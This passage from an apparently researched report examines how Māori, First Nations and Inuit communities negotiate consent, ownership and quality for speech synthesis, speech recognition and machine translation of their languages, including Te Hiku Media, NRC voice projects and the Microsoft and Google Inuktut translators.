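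Taiuru's terms are also looser than Te Hiku's in one respect, because anyone may freely use and distribute the data for non-commercial purposes as long as the licence stays attached. This is close to a standard Creative Commons non-commercial licence, although the preamble criticises Creative Commons by name. A hapū that published its recordings on these terms would have no say over a non-commercial use it disliked. Taiuru's licences also depend on the same courts and the same contract and copyright law as Te Hiku's, so they would be no easier to enforce.

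### A voice for three tribes

Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, has avoided much of this difficulty by building for one dialect with one speaker. He and his student Kingsley Eng made a synthetic voice that reads text aloud in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. The university announced it in September 2025, while it was still in testing, and it was ready for use by May 2026.

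The voice belongs to Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher who agreed to the project and received payment. She first recorded four and a half hours of passages from books, then read lists of sentences and rare words that a Māori linguist had prepared. The final dataset was 7 hours and 45 minutes long, far less than the hundreds of hours that developers usually recommend. Keegan and Eng made up for some of the shortage by converting the text into symbols for sounds before training, so the model did not have to learn Māori pronunciation from spelling. Vowel length alone separates *keke* (cake), *kēkē* (armpit) and *kekē* (to creak).

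The finished voice has a word error rate of 6.78 per cent, or about one word in fifteen. Researchers usually measure this for a synthetic voice by having a person or a speech recogniser transcribe what it says, then comparing the transcript with the original text. The figure measures how intelligible the voice is, so it does not mean that Keegan's system is more accurate than Te Hiku's recogniser, which turns speech into text. To test how natural the voice sounded, the team played human and synthetic recordings to 68 fluent speakers, who told them apart 65 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Some of the listeners were Katipa's relatives.

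Google paid for part of the work. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) describes the money as an unsolicited gift with no conditions, which Keegan at first suspected was a hoax. Google claimed no share of the ownership. Keegan says the voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property rules, but from a Māori point of view it belongs to the collective, because it came down to her through her ancestors. He has not released the model publicly. In May 2026 he was discussing guardianship with Katipa's three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, and a Wellington company had donated a year of hosting and computing. The guardians will decide who may use the voice.

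Katipa could one day want the voice withdrawn when the three iwi want to keep it in schools. Taiuru's principle that collective rights sometimes prevail might favour the iwi, but New Zealand law would probably favour her. A written agreement could settle this now, while everyone is on good terms.

Keegan sees the project as a template for other tribes, and in Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI* (2026) he argues that tools for particular dialects preserve a richness that a general, common Māori loses. Needing so little speech is also a risk. If eight hours of clean speech is enough, many elders with long radio careers have left enough recordings for a stranger to copy their voices.

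### Whisper never signed anything

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web and released it with open weights in September 2022. Context reports that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori. That is 0.2 per cent of the total, but more than three times what Te Hiku had for its early models. OpenAI did not respond to Context's request for comment.

Four members of Te Hiku's team responded in a long post, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Its central questions, which the programmer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, were where OpenAI had got its Indigenous data, who had given it access, and who had given it the right to build something from the data and open-source the result. According to Best of AI's summary of the post, published under the same title, Te Hiku fine-tuned Whisper on te reo and New Zealand English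 and cut its errors significantly, but said it would not use such a model in production on ethical grounds. Te Hiku's own licence did not forbid such use.

The licence could not help here, because a contract binds only the people who sign it, and audio can be collected from public websites without signing anything. Te Hiku could rely on copyright if some of the 1,381 hours came from its own broadcasts. But it would first have to prove that they did, and the audio could have come from many sources. New Zealand had 21 tribal radio stations in 2021, as well as national broadcasters and recordings that people had uploaded themselves. Te Hiku would then have to defeat the argument that training on published material is lawful. If it won, it might get money for particular recordings, but the copies of Whisper that people have already downloaded would still transcribe te reo.

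Holding the recordings itself gives Te Hiku more protection than a licence does. It keeps its archive on its own platform, partly to avoid the terms of YouTube and Facebook, and Jones wants small, Indigenous-owned computing centres so that communities can process their recordings locally. But Te Hiku reports that 84 per cent of the members of its tribes live outside the Far North, and it puts programmes online to reach them. Scrapers can copy any programme that plays without a login.

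Nor is there any sign that Te Hiku has had to enforce the licence against someone who did sign. Te Hiku, Kukutai and Taiuru all write about the licence at length without mentioning a breach, a lawsuit or withdrawn access. This may mean that screening applicants works, or that nobody has caught an offender. No judge seems to have ruled on what kaitiakitanga requires of a licensee. Natives in Tech, a group of Indigenous programmers in North America, faces the same uncertainty. The group wants terms for its *Indigenous OSS License* project that would hold up in court, and its organisers say they still have to work out what those would be.

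New legislation could bind companies that never sign a licence. *AI on Our Terms* (Tukaki, 2026) reported that New Zealand's Labour Party promised protections for artists and creators and tougher rules for big technology firms in September 2026, before the general election. Protections for creators would help a singer or broadcaster whose recording ended up in a training set, but they would help a people much less, because copyright does not cover a language. Kukutai concludes that the best defence may be Māori communities themselves.

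For Te Hiku, that defence depends partly on keeping its tools better than those of global companies. Jones told Scoop in September 2024 that these companies set a much lower standard for Māori pronunciation and have no proficient speakers involved in making their tools. But general chatbots now write the language fluently, and ElevenLabs reports that its speech recogniser makes fewer than half as many errors in Māori as Whisper. If companies can match Te Hiku using audio they took from the web, they will have no reason to sign its licence.

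## Synthetic voices in First Nations languages in Canada

Unlike a translation tool trained on a dictionary, a synthetic voice sounds like the person whose recordings trained it, and it can speak sentences that person never said. Where a language has a dozen fluent speakers, most listeners will recognize the voice, which may belong to a teacher they see every morning or an elder who has died. Releasing a voice therefore takes permission from the speaker, or from whoever may answer for a speaker who has died, as well as from the community.

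*Exploring Cross-Lingual Voice Conversion Methods for Anonymizing Low-Resource Text-to-Speech* (Wang, Pine and Geng, 2026) describes two risks to a person whose voice is synthesized. People may doubt the speaker's command of the language if the program mispronounces words, and a fraudster who obtains the program could use the voice to deceive people who trust it. Te Taka Keegan, who built the Waikato-Maniapoto voice, told 1News in *What is real?* (2025) that "voices are identity", and saw a "clear possibility" of reviving a voice where enough recordings exist. Communities in Canada differ on whether voices should be revived.

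### A million verb forms to record

The longest-running Canadian project began with the difficulty of teaching verbs in Kanien'kéha, or Mohawk, which has about 2,350 speakers in Ontario, Quebec and New York State. The verbs fuse subject and object, so *senòn:wes* means "you like it" and *takenòn:wes* means "you like me". Onkwawenna Kentyohkwa, an adult immersion school at Six Nations of the Grand River, worked with the National Research Council (NRC), a federal research body, on a program that generates these forms, and students kept asking to hear them spoken.

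In *Requirements and Motivations of Low-Resource Speech Synthesis for Language Revitalization*, Pine, Wells and colleagues (2022) put the number of forms at 247,450 and expected it to exceed a million. A teacher recording 200 forms an hour, four hours a day, would need over a year to record 247,450 and nearly five years to record a million. The team therefore tested, in three languages, how little recorded speech could train a usable voice.

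| Language | Speech used | Speaker | What the speaker read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanien'kéha | 3.46 hours | Satewas Harvey Gabriel, a translator | Parts of the Bible, in the late 1990s |
| Gitksan | 35 minutes | Aidan Pine, the lead researcher and an intermediate speaker | Sentences from stories |
| SENĆOŦEN | 26 minutes | PENÁĆ (David Underwood), a teacher | Two stories first told by the elder Chris Paul |

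The Kanien'kéha total could have been much larger. The Bible recordings ran to 24 hours, but Satewas was the only speaker still living, and community members told the researchers that it would be inappropriate to use the voices of the dead. The team used a speaker-identification program to remove the other speakers. The team also dropped clips with technical faults, so the community's decision accounts for only part of the reduction.

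Developers at the time assumed that a voice needed tens of hours of recorded speech. That was true of Tacotron2, a popular design that has to learn how to produce each sound while also learning which stretch of the recording matches which letter. With too little data, it never learns the matching, and it skips or repeats words. The team used FastSpeech2, which leaves the matching to a separate program. That program marks how long each sound lasts in the recordings, and the model trains on those durations.

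The researchers compared the two designs in English, where recorded speech is plentiful and listeners are easy to find. They recruited thirty people online to rate the voices and excluded two who had apparently not listened. FastSpeech2 trained on one hour of speech did not score significantly differently from Tacotron2 trained on ten, and FastSpeech2 trained on three hours matched Tacotron2 trained on twenty-four. Tacotron2 was unintelligible when trained on five hours or less.

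This is good news for small languages, though it doesn't fully apply to the smallest. The ratings varied a lot between listeners, so the test could have missed a real difference, and the average ratings kept rising with more data. Listeners rated the English voices trained on 15 and 30 minutes of speech significantly worse than all the others, and the Gitksan and SENĆOŦEN voices had about that much training data.

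### Who judged the voices

Researchers usually ask dozens of native speakers how natural a synthetic voice sounds. SENĆOŦEN had 16 fluent speakers and 165 semi-speakers in 2022, according to *Supporting SENCOTEN Language Documentation Efforts with Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025). Pine and colleagues could not run a listening test in the language because its few speakers were too busy.

Teachers, learners and linguists with at least some familiarity with the other two languages, Kanien'kéha and Gitksan, judged those voices. Six people compared Kanien'kéha voices, and 72 per cent of their answers favoured the new voice over an older kind that joins up recorded snippets. Twelve people gave the Gitksan voice an average of 3.56 out of 5, against 4.63 for the real recordings.

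The researchers also asked whether listeners would be comfortable hearing any of the voices online, in a dictionary or verb conjugator, if no other recording existed. Five of the six Kanien'kéha listeners and seven of the twelve Gitksan listeners said yes. The rest said maybe. This question comes closest to the issue of release, but it covered only cases where no other recording existed, and the listeners answered for themselves, not for their communities.

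The communities told the team that a good opinion from a few widely respected speakers would be enough in practice. Although a few speakers are a poor statistical sample, their opinion may be better evidence for a decision about release than a hundred anonymous scores, because they have to answer to their neighbours for what they approve.

Politeness can also distort listeners' ratings of synthetic voices. Two raters completed the Ojibwe survey in *Developing multilingual speech synthesis system for Ojibwe, Mi'kmaq, and Maliseet* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). One gave full marks to every sample of a particular woman's voice, real or synthetic, and the researchers suspect that the rater did not want to criticise her. Her best synthetic version averaged 4.77 against 4.74 for her real speech, but these scores are weak evidence of its quality. The researchers could not get ratings for Mi'kmaq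 or Maliseet.

### Who holds the recordings and the models

In 2022 the NRC funded a follow-up project. National Research Council Canada's *Speech generation for Indigenous language education* lists among the partners Onkwawenna Kentyohkwa; the W̱SÁNEĆ School Board on Vancouver Island, whose language is SENĆOŦEN; and Blue Quills, an Indigenous-run university working on Plains Cree. The project aims to develop a procedure that other communities can follow without the NRC's expertise or extra money. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* records a separate agreement worth C$201,250, from 2022 to 2025, for a SENĆOŦEN voice and verb conjugator. The description refers to "our SENĆOŦEN immersion program", so this money apparently went to the people doing the teaching.

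The researchers have published their code but withheld nearly everything else. Pine and colleagues did not release the datasets from 2022 because they believed communities should control, own and distribute both their data and the resulting models. Wang, Pine and Geng withhold the weights of their newer SENĆOŦEN and Plains Cree voices and say the communities have "sole ownership" of the models. This is a strong commitment, but it appears in a paper's ethics statement. Neither paper includes a contract or says whose computers hold the files, and OCAP's fourth principle, possession, depends on who holds them.

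Pine and colleagues also propose publishing audio from a synthetic voice without releasing the voice itself. For a verb conjugator, the developer can generate audio for every verb form in advance and put the files on a server. Students can play "you like me" but can't type in new sentences, so they can't use the voice of someone everybody knows for obscenities or forged messages. The drawback is that teachers can't make audio for new vocabulary lists.

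The audio files themselves would still need protection. At a second each, 247,450 forms come to almost 69 hours of speech with matching text, while Satewas's synthetic voice took three and a half hours of speech to build. Synthetic recordings of single words are poor material for building another voice, but anyone who copied the whole set would have a lot of it.

The W̱SÁNEĆ School Board moved slowly with its synthetic voice. In Cabin Radio's *Can AI be a tool for Indigenous language revitalization*, from about 2023, the board's language co-ordinator, Tye Swallow, called the early results "quite incredible". Staff had nicknamed the voice "cyber PENÁĆ" and could still hear a metallic twang. Swallow also worried that somebody could make an elder's voice say something nasty. The board was not using the voice in classrooms, and the community was still discussing this kind of technology. By 2026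 the researchers had about four hours of SENĆOŦEN from two speakers and were looking for ways to disguise the speakers.

### Disguising the speaker

If the danger is that listeners will recognise the speaker, a developer could give the program someone else's voice. A 2025 study of Haida showed that this can have drawbacks. Haida is spoken in south-east Alaska and on the islands of Haida Gwaii off British Columbia, and has fewer than ten fluent speakers. In *Towards low-resource text-to-speech generation for Indigenous Pacific Northwest languages*, Alper, Basu and colleagues trained a voice on about 30 minutes of phrases spoken by Áljuhl (Erma Lawrence), most of them from 1974. The recordings were already on a public website.

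Áljuhl has died. Her immediate family gave oral permission for educational use, and the researchers kept the family informed. The researchers were still seeking permission from the linguist who runs the website. The team includes Haida scholars, but it says that researchers started the project and the community did not lead it. The team has not released the model and wants explicit community consensus before any teaching use.

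The researchers built one version from the original recordings. For the other, they cleaned up the sound with an Adobe tool, used ElevenLabs' voice changer to convert about 50 clips to a stock male voice, and added the converted clips to the training data. A co-author, a linguist with expertise in Haida, scored 14 sentences from each version.

| Measure | Original voice | Disguised voice |
|---|---|---|
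| Uvular consonants, made far back in the mouth | 100% | 47% |
| Ejectives, consonants released with a pop from a closed throat | 90% | 43% |
| Natural pitch | 94% | 70% |
| Overall | 89% | 56% |

The voice changer often replaced Haida sounds with different ones. It turned *sg̱íw*, an edible seaweed, into "spíw", which isn't a Haida word. The voice was built solely to help with pronunciation, so Alper and colleagues judged the disguised version unusable for teaching.

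The experiment probably overstates how much disguising a voice worsens the results. At four to ten seconds a clip, the male voice was built from three to eight minutes of already distorted speech, so lack of data may explain some of the gap. One person did the scoring and could almost certainly tell which version was which. The method is also awkward because disguising an elder's voice meant putting her recordings through commercial companies' tools. Alper and colleagues do not discuss what the companies may do with them.

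Wang, Pine and Geng tried a more careful method on Plains Cree and SENĆOŦEN. They trained the model on 53 hours of English alongside the Indigenous speech, then used a sample from an English speaker to set the voice. On an automated voice-similarity scale where 1 means identical, the ordinary Plains Cree voice scored 0.87 and the disguised one 0.63. The researchers could lower the score to 0.52, but the resulting speech had a strong English accent, and a language identifier's confidence score for Plains Cree fell from 0.67 to almost nothing.

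Labelling the language for the model kept the accent right with a voice similarity of 0.63, and the researchers consider this the most robust method. For SENĆOŦEN, similarity reached only 0.69, and no program exists that could check the accent. The researchers ran no formal listening tests because there are so few speakers. A few relatives could quickly judge whether they recognise the voice, which the similarity score does not measure.

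### An Ojibwe voice that teachers did not know about

The Seven Generations Education Institute, which is controlled by a board representing ten First Nations in north-western Ontario, asked for an online platform for learning Ojibwe. Before work began on the synthetic Ojibwe voice, a partner organisation went to community elders with tobacco and a gift, in the traditional way, and asked whether to undertake it. The elders were in favour, and *A text-to-speech synthesis system for Border Lakes Ojibwe* (Hammerly, Fougère and colleagues, 2023) reports that the project team continued to consult them.

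The main speaker, who learned most of his Ojibwe as an adult, was paid to record at home. The first voice used 11.6 hours of his speech. He and the two elders who were also recording own their recordings and may withdraw at any time. Reviewers and academic audiences asked whether the team had blocked obscene speech. It had not, because the elders believed that every part of the language has its place and trusted the community to use the tool with respect.

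The team put the voice on the platform, which had over 3,000 active users. One of the partners then surveyed the teachers and found that they weren't using the voice and didn't know it existed.

Chan and Hammerly ran two online workshops, with five teachers in all, to find out why (*Evaluating Indigenous language speech synthesis for education*, 2025). Some of the causes were mundane. Only teachers' accounts could open the tool, and it was four clicks from the home page. Several participants thought the "Speak!" button meant they should talk into the microphone.

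The voice was that of a middle-aged man, and the teachers also wanted women's and younger voices. One pointed out that some pupils may have trauma involving men. Another teacher's pupils laugh at cartoons dubbed into Ojibwe because the characters sound so old. The tool also accepts only the standard spelling, which some school districts don't teach, so a pupil who misspells a word hears the misspelling read aloud.

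In 19 of 20 ratings, the teachers agreed that the voice's pronunciation was accurate. One noted that it could teach the difference between *-yaan* ("I") and *-yan* ("you"), which learners confuse. They planned lessons around the voice, with phrasebooks and flashcards that pupils could take home to their parents. But the five teachers came from the platform's own mailing list, received C$50 an hour and had just spent two hours thinking about the tool, and the study did not check whether they kept using it.

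Elders can approve a tool because it does no harm and respects the language, even if teachers have no use for it in class. The elders' approval allows a developer to release the tool, but the developer also needs to know from teachers whether it is useful enough to justify the time elders spent recording.

One workshop participant wanted synthetic speech to preserve elders' voices, since "we will lose their voices as well". Kanien'kéha speakers had ruled out using the voices of the dead, but Áljuhl's family had permitted the use of hers. Developers therefore cannot assume that one community's decision applies to another.

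### What the June 2026 statement demands

The First Peoples' Cultural Council, the Endangered Languages Project and Aidan Pine, who also leads the NRC's speech work, based the demands in their June 2026 statement on this kind of experience. They want companies to let their "community collaborators" own all data and models, get a language authority's consent before publishing either openly, and renew that consent before deployment. They also want access to data and models to require permission, and communities to decide how anyone uses or distributes synthetic speech.

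Pine and the two organisations also give communities ten questions to put to technology companies. In order of stage, with the original numbers, they are these:

| Stage | What to ask the company |
|---|---|
| Before building | What does it intend, and how does it get consent before creating a model? (1) Where did the training data come from, and did communities agree as well as copyright holders? (2) |
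| While building | Does it consult speakers before it builds and publishes? (3) Does it form lasting relationships or hold one-off consultations? (5) |
| Before release | Which qualified speakers test the model, and who gave them a mandate? (6) Who weighs risks against benefits? (7) How does the company stop poor models from going out? (8) |
| After release | How does it respond to objections? (8) How does it pay communities and share the benefits? (9) |
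| At any point | Do its policies fit OCAP, CARE and FAIR? (4) What is its record with Indigenous languages? (10) |

The third question names Meta, which the statement accuses of building voices for four Indigenous languages in Canada without the speakers' permission.

The list is useful, and a council could send it as it stands. Its main weakness is on refusal, because nearly all the questions are about processes, and a company can describe a process without saying what happens when a community says no. No question covers whether the company will publish the weights or whether it would take a model down. The fourth question also groups FAIR with OCAP and CARE, but FAIR is an open-data standard, and CARE was meant to fill its gaps. A company that publishes everything could truthfully answer that it follows FAIR.

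*Check Before You Tech* (2020), an older checklist from the First Peoples' Cultural Council for community language teams choosing apps, covers the earlier decision about whether to have a tool at all. The Council tells teams that only people speaking a language to each other every day can revitalise it, not an app, and has them consider solutions without technology first. Later questions cover running costs, what happens if the company folds, and whether the community gets its data back in a usable format.

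Asking three of the guide's questions would have revealed much of the Ojibwe trouble early: who will use the technology, whether it works with the community's writing system, and what might keep people from using it. The guide was written before synthetic voices were easy to make, and it covers data but doesn't mention models. A team using it today would also need to ask who keeps the trained voice.

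### Which demands the speech projects meet

| Demand | NRC-led voices | Haida prototype | Ojibwe voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community owns the data | Yes, according to the researchers | Unsettled; the recordings were already public | Each speaker owns his or her recordings |
| Community owns the model | Yes, according to the researchers | Intended for the Haida people; no formal ownership reported | Not stated |
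| No open release without consent | Met; weights withheld | Met; nothing released | Met as far as reported; a hosted service for teachers |
| Fresh consent before deployment | Not documented | Promised | Elders consulted throughout; no separate approval reported |

All three meet the ban on open release, which is the easiest demand to meet because it requires no action. The NRC-led work comes closest to meeting all the demands. This is unsurprising, since its technical lead helped write them, but it shows that a publicly funded laboratory can work this way and still publish research. Wang, Yang and colleagues also kept their Ojibwe, Mi'kmaq and Maliseet recordings private, because the speakers had not consented to publication and feared misuse.

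Ownership is harder to settle because "community collaborators" could mean a speaker, a school board or a First Nation. If the Ojibwe speaker owned his recordings and withdrew them, the platform would have to retire or retrain a voice requested by the institute of ten First Nations. If the institute owned everything, he might need its permission to withdraw his voice. The statement does not specify which arrangement applies. An agreement could give the community control over use of the model and leave the speaker a personal right to withdraw.

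### Whether English-level quality is out of reach

Pine and the two organisations say that, to their knowledge, almost no AI technology can currently reach English-level quality in any Indigenous language. This matters for release decisions because a council that believes it will be suspicious of any impressive demonstration.

*BYOL* (2026), a paper on bringing more languages into large language models, tested several chatbots on the same multiple-choice questions in English and in Inuktitut, the Inuit language of Canada's eastern Arctic. Accuracy was over 50 per cent lower in Inuktitut. Translating the questions into English first narrowed the gap, with a gain of 11.5 per cent for GPT-5. Newer models may well do better.

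Fluent Māori speakers did only somewhat better than chance at telling Keegan's synthetic voice from the real one, which broadly supports the University of Waikato's description of the voice as difficult to distinguish from the original speaker. Microsoft's *Amplifying Inuktitut Voices in the Digital Age with the Power of Technology* makes a similar claim about the company's two Inuktitut voices but reports no test to support it.

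Reading aloud in te reo Māori looks like an exception to "almost every". The exception does not extend to SENĆOŦEN, for which nobody has been able to run a listening test. A voice can also sound natural without being good for teaching. Pine and colleagues note that teachers pronounce new words with exaggerated care, and that adjusting the pitch, length and loudness of ordinary synthetic speech does not reproduce this.

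Together, the two results for Inuktitut also raise a concern, because a language can have a convincing voice long before it has a chatbot that understands it. Alper and colleagues hope to connect their Haida voice to a language model for conversation practice. If the voice were ready first, learners would hear the model's mistakes in the accent of one of the last fluent elders.

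## Commercial translators made with Inuit and Māori partners

Microsoft added Inuktitut to Microsoft Translator on 27 January 2021, after the Government of Nunavut, the elected government of Canada's northernmost territory, supplied the training texts. The same arrangement later led to Microsoft's two Inuktitut voices. Google added the language to Google Translate on 17 October 2024, after consulting Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami (ITK), the national organisation of Inuit in Canada. Both partners influenced the result, but the companies own the models. No agreement appears to be public in either case, so outsiders can't tell whether either partner could have the language removed.

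Inuktut is the collective name for the Inuit languages of Canada, which about 40,000 people speak. Most speak Inuktitut. Inuinnaqtun, in western Nunavut, has fewer than 600 mother-tongue speakers. Inuit write Inuktut in syllabics, a script with its own characters, or in Roman letters.

### Nunavut goes to Microsoft

The government approached Microsoft first. According to Microsoft (2022), the government's own online translation service did not work with the computer systems it installed in 2020, and its chief information officer, Dean Wells, asked his Microsoft account manager for help. Officials needed a faster method because a team of up to five translators took about two months to translate a 300-page document.

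Nunavut publishes its official documents in English, French and Inuktut, which produces a large amount of parallel data. *Found In Translation* (Miron, 2021) quotes Microsoft data scientist Christian Federmann calling this data "a big treasure". Microsoft trained its model on about 20 million words of public documents, far more than the 3,155 sentence pairs used for the Guarani Mbya translator.

Microsoft (2021) credits volunteer speakers with testing the first version. For the 2022 update, which added Inuinnaqtun, the government hired Jeela Palluq-Cloutier, a translator and teacher from Igloolik, to rate sentences from zero to 100 per cent. Russell (2025) reports in *Found in translation* that the zeros included "prime rib" translated as "prime minister" and "condo" translated as the Inuktitut for "condom". Neither partner has published the average rating or the minimum score a model needed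 for release.

The first version was released with serious errors. Solomon Awa of Inuit Uqausinginnik Taiguusiliuqtiit, Nunavut's Inuit language authority, told VICE in *New Tech Can Finally Translate Inuit Language* that some translations gave the opposite meaning, and that less fluent readers might not notice. Louis-Jacques Dorais, a retired researcher of the language, found that "I ate macaroni last year" came out as "May you have been lazy last year", though he called the tool a "tour de force". Nunavut's languages commissioner, Karliin Aariak, also welcomed it as a first step towards getting businesses and public bodies to meet their duties under the language laws.

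Awa tried the translator after hearing about it, which suggests he had no part in testing it. Microsoft's launch notice doesn't mention the language authority either. A government may therefore give consent without involving the body whose job is to judge the language, even when both belong to the same territory.

The government did get regular updates. On 1 February 2022, at the start of Nunavut's Inuktut language month, Microsoft added Inuinnaqtun, Roman spelling for Inuktitut and an improved Inuktitut model. Peesker (2022) writes in *Government of Nunavut preserving endangered Inuit languages and culture* that community members had asked for Inuinnaqtun and more Inuktitut updates, and that the Kitikmeot Heritage Society, a cultural organisation in western Nunavut, helped make the Inuinnaqtun addition possible. The 2021 launch had also come just before language month, so the government's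 calendar probably influenced both dates. The Government of Nunavut advertised a public course on the translator later in February 2022.

Corrections were harder to get. In October 2022 the government and Microsoft held a meeting to ask for children's books and other everyday texts, because a model trained on official documents covered little ordinary speech. Jamal (2022), in *How do you say ‘narcissistic’ in Inuktut?*, reports that Teresa Hughes, deputy minister of the department leading the project, had got "somebody that is soft" for "narcissistic". When she asked how they could deal with completely wrong translations, she was told that more data would help and that users could meanwhile suggest corrections through Bing, so even she apparently had no quick way to get a word changed.

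The synthetic voices followed on 6 December 2024. Speakers from Nunavut recorded the training audio, and Palluq-Cloutier and her husband checked the transcripts. Microsoft says the finished voices, named Siqiniq and Taqqiq after the sun and the moon, are distinct from the recordings. If listeners can't recognise a contributor, there is less danger of somebody making an elder appear to say things they never said, which worried the W̱SÁNEĆ School Board. The Government of Nunavut (2024) stresses that the voices do not replace professional interpreters.

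### Google builds first, then consults

Isaac Caswell, a Google engineer, began the work on Inuktut in 2020 as part of a plan to cover the world's 1,000 most-spoken languages. Google did not need the Government of Nunavut to provide data. Cabin Radio's *How Google Translate learned Inuktut* explains that professionally translated records of the government's proceedings were already online, and that Caswell and a colleague built a base model before they approached ITK.

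Google's model at first worked only in syllabics, while ITK was promoting *qaliujaaqpait*, a common Roman spelling for all the dialects. Caswell told Radio Canada International, in *Inuktut becomes 1st Indigenous language spoken in Canada to be on Google*, that without ITK's help the company could only have launched in syllabics, which would have undermined ITK's work. ITK and Google built a converter together, and Google held the release until it could support both scripts.

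ITK also helped Google work out whether the tool made too many mistakes, Caswell said in Williams, *Google Translate adds Inuktut language to its online service*. On the public evidence this was a successful consultation, since nobody has said that Google promised to wait for ITK's approval. ITK may still have had a veto in practice, because a launch it had called premature would have embarrassed Google. ITK was pleased with the result, and its president, Natan Obed, called the addition "reconciliation in action". Google warned in its launch notice that the tool would "still make many mistakes".

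| Decision | Microsoft and the Government of Nunavut | Google and ITK |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to start | The government asked | Google chose the language |
| Training texts | The government supplied them | Google used texts already online |
| Scripts | Syllabics in 2021, Roman letters in 2022 | Both at launch, with ITK's help |
| Dialects | Inuinnaqtun added in 2022 | No choice of dialect at launch |
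| Testing | Volunteers, then a speaker the government hired | ITK and other speakers advised |
| Launch date | Fitted to language month | Google's decision, after both scripts worked |
| Withdrawal | No public terms | No public terms |

Users notice problems with dialect most. Jesse Fraser, an ITK adviser, hoped that people might one day be able to choose their dialect. One reader of Williams's article noticed that words such as "caribou" sometimes appeared in the northern Baffin Island form and sometimes in the form used in Nunavik, the Inuit region of northern Quebec. The reader worried that if Inuit did not agree on standards, the tools would in effect set them. The same problem arose with Nheengatu spelling, but here it affects a service that anybody with a phone can use.

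Professional translators find Google's version useful for small jobs. Suzie Napayok-Short, who interprets for the Northwest Territories legislature, tested it with "legally, my hands are tied". The translation described hands tied with rope, and she was impressed that it came so close. One of the two translators in Nunatsiaq News' *‘My name is Jeannie and I am from Inukjuak’* advised against using Google's version for reports. The other, Jeannie Nayoumealuk, used both companies' tools to research uncommon words and proofread.

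People who can't read the original language may benefit most from translation tools, but they are also the least able to catch errors. While preparing for a tooth extraction in Quebec, Palluq-Cloutier used Microsoft Translator to read the French after-care sheet in Inuktitut. Palluq-Cloutier understood the translation perfectly, but only someone who also read the French could tell whether it was accurate.

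### What happened after Māori speakers had helped

Google Translate has included te reo Māori since December 2013. At the launch, Google thanked Māori-speaking volunteers, who had translated thousands of words and phrases, and Te Taka Keegan, who had researched translation tools while working at the company. In a small study that summer, a student at Keegan's university asked six Māori speakers about the new service. Five supported it, but all six found errors, and the group asked how anyone could correct them. Most thought that supporters of the language should lead the corrections.

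Five and a half years later, at a talk in Victoria, British Columbia, Keegan showed a Māori sentence that Google had once translated as "Today I greet you all" and now translated as "I would like to thank you all" (Smith 2019, *The New Corporate Threat to Indigenous Languages*). *Mihi* can mean greeting or thanking, so the new version isn't absurd, but Keegan thought most of the changes were for the worse. "We haven't had any input into that change," he said. The system gathered data and updated itself. The volunteers had helped get the language onto the service, but they had no say over later versions.

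Keegan offered Microsoft's approach as a better model, and Smith reports that he considered it community-driven. Keegan's chapter *Machine translation for te reo Māori* describes how Microsoft opened its Translator Hub to Māori in 2013. The service let language communities train their own translation systems. Microsoft also paid for or provided legal help to set up a charitable trust, registered in 2015, that collects translated texts for research. Microsoft has no seat on the trust, but it may use the collection, like anyone else researching the language.

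The Hub went unused until 2017, when a student, Jasmin Cairns, trained a system on about 134,000 sentence pairs from the trust and two universities. She compared it with Google Translate using automatic scores and two proficient speakers' checks of 1,000 outputs, and found no significant difference. A modest collection that Māori institutions had gathered themselves was enough to match Google's system, though neither system was reliable. In 2016, a candidate for mayor of Hamilton had put his profile through Google Translate, and the faulty Māori translation went to every home in the city.

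Microsoft released its public Māori translator in November 2019, after working with the Māori Language Commission on other products for more than 14 years. The Auckland University of Technology (AUT, 2019) says that its staff and students provided thousands of translations. Keegan praised the project four months before the launch. He had helped to guide it from the beginning, so he knew it well but was not a neutral judge of it. Lynch (2019), in *Smart te reo Māori application aims to support Māori language learning*, says that Microsoft's technology would let the company continually update the translations. Keegan had complained about Google having that power, and none of the announcements describes the trust or the commission having a say in how Microsoft uses it.

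By 2026 Keegan was asking for more than input. In Glasswings' *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026), he complains that overseas companies scraped Māori data without consulting speakers and that "we don't own the output". Microsoft's translator involved more consultation than that, but it gives Māori speakers no more ownership.

### What an elected government can agree to

The Nheengatu researchers could not find one body to speak for several peoples, a problem that an elected government solves. The Government of Nunavut has a language department and staff to negotiate, and voters can remove it. Spano and Zhang (2025), in a law article, compare its partnership with Microsoft to the Te Hiku Media case and find the partnership more favourable.

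The Nunavut government's authority is limited because it represents all the territory's residents, about 85 per cent of whom are Inuit, and does not represent Inuit in Nunavik or Labrador, whose language the same service translates. ITK represents Inuit across Canada, but a national body's enthusiasm can hide regional disagreement.

The government also had less bargaining power than it seems. Its legislature had given the National Research Council the transcripts of its debates from 1999 to 2017, for a parallel-text collection that the Council planned to publish openly. Te Hiku can keep its recordings private, but a government that serves its citizens in Inuktut has to publish documents in Inuktut, and Google showed that a company can build on such documents without asking. Refusing Microsoft might have delayed a translator, but probably would not have prevented one.

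Nunavut could offer Microsoft the time of good speakers, new texts and its business as a customer. A large customer can complain and expect an answer, but Nunavut had moved its systems to Microsoft's cloud after a ransomware attack, and Wells called the company "an extension of our family" in a Microsoft press release (2021). Such close ties would make it awkward to threaten Microsoft over a bad translation.

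Microsoft and the government came close to sharing decisions when they built the translator, because Microsoft wanted the government's texts and the government wanted Microsoft's engineers. The government has less say in how the translator is run. If Microsoft replaced the model with one that handled Inuinnaqtun worse, the government could stop sending new texts, but it couldn't bring back the old model, which is on Microsoft's computers. An agreement could require notice of each new version, a test by speakers the government chooses, and removal on request. All three are possible because the translator is a hosted service.

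### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Both translators were still in use, and the criticism had shifted from their mistakes to who holds the data. *Safe Mode*, published in Up Here in September 2026, describes the Microsoft project as a widely praised success. It says the obvious downside for northerners who work in AI is that the government had "handed over its data to Big Tech". The documents were already public, so this complaint is more convincing about who profits than about secrecy. The government had expected an Inuinnaqtun voice in 2025, but it is unclear whether one appeared.

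Microsoft has since moved on to language models for Inuktut through its AI for Good Lab. A chatbot can write new text on any subject, a much wider use than translation, so an agreement about a translator would not cover it under free, prior and informed consent.

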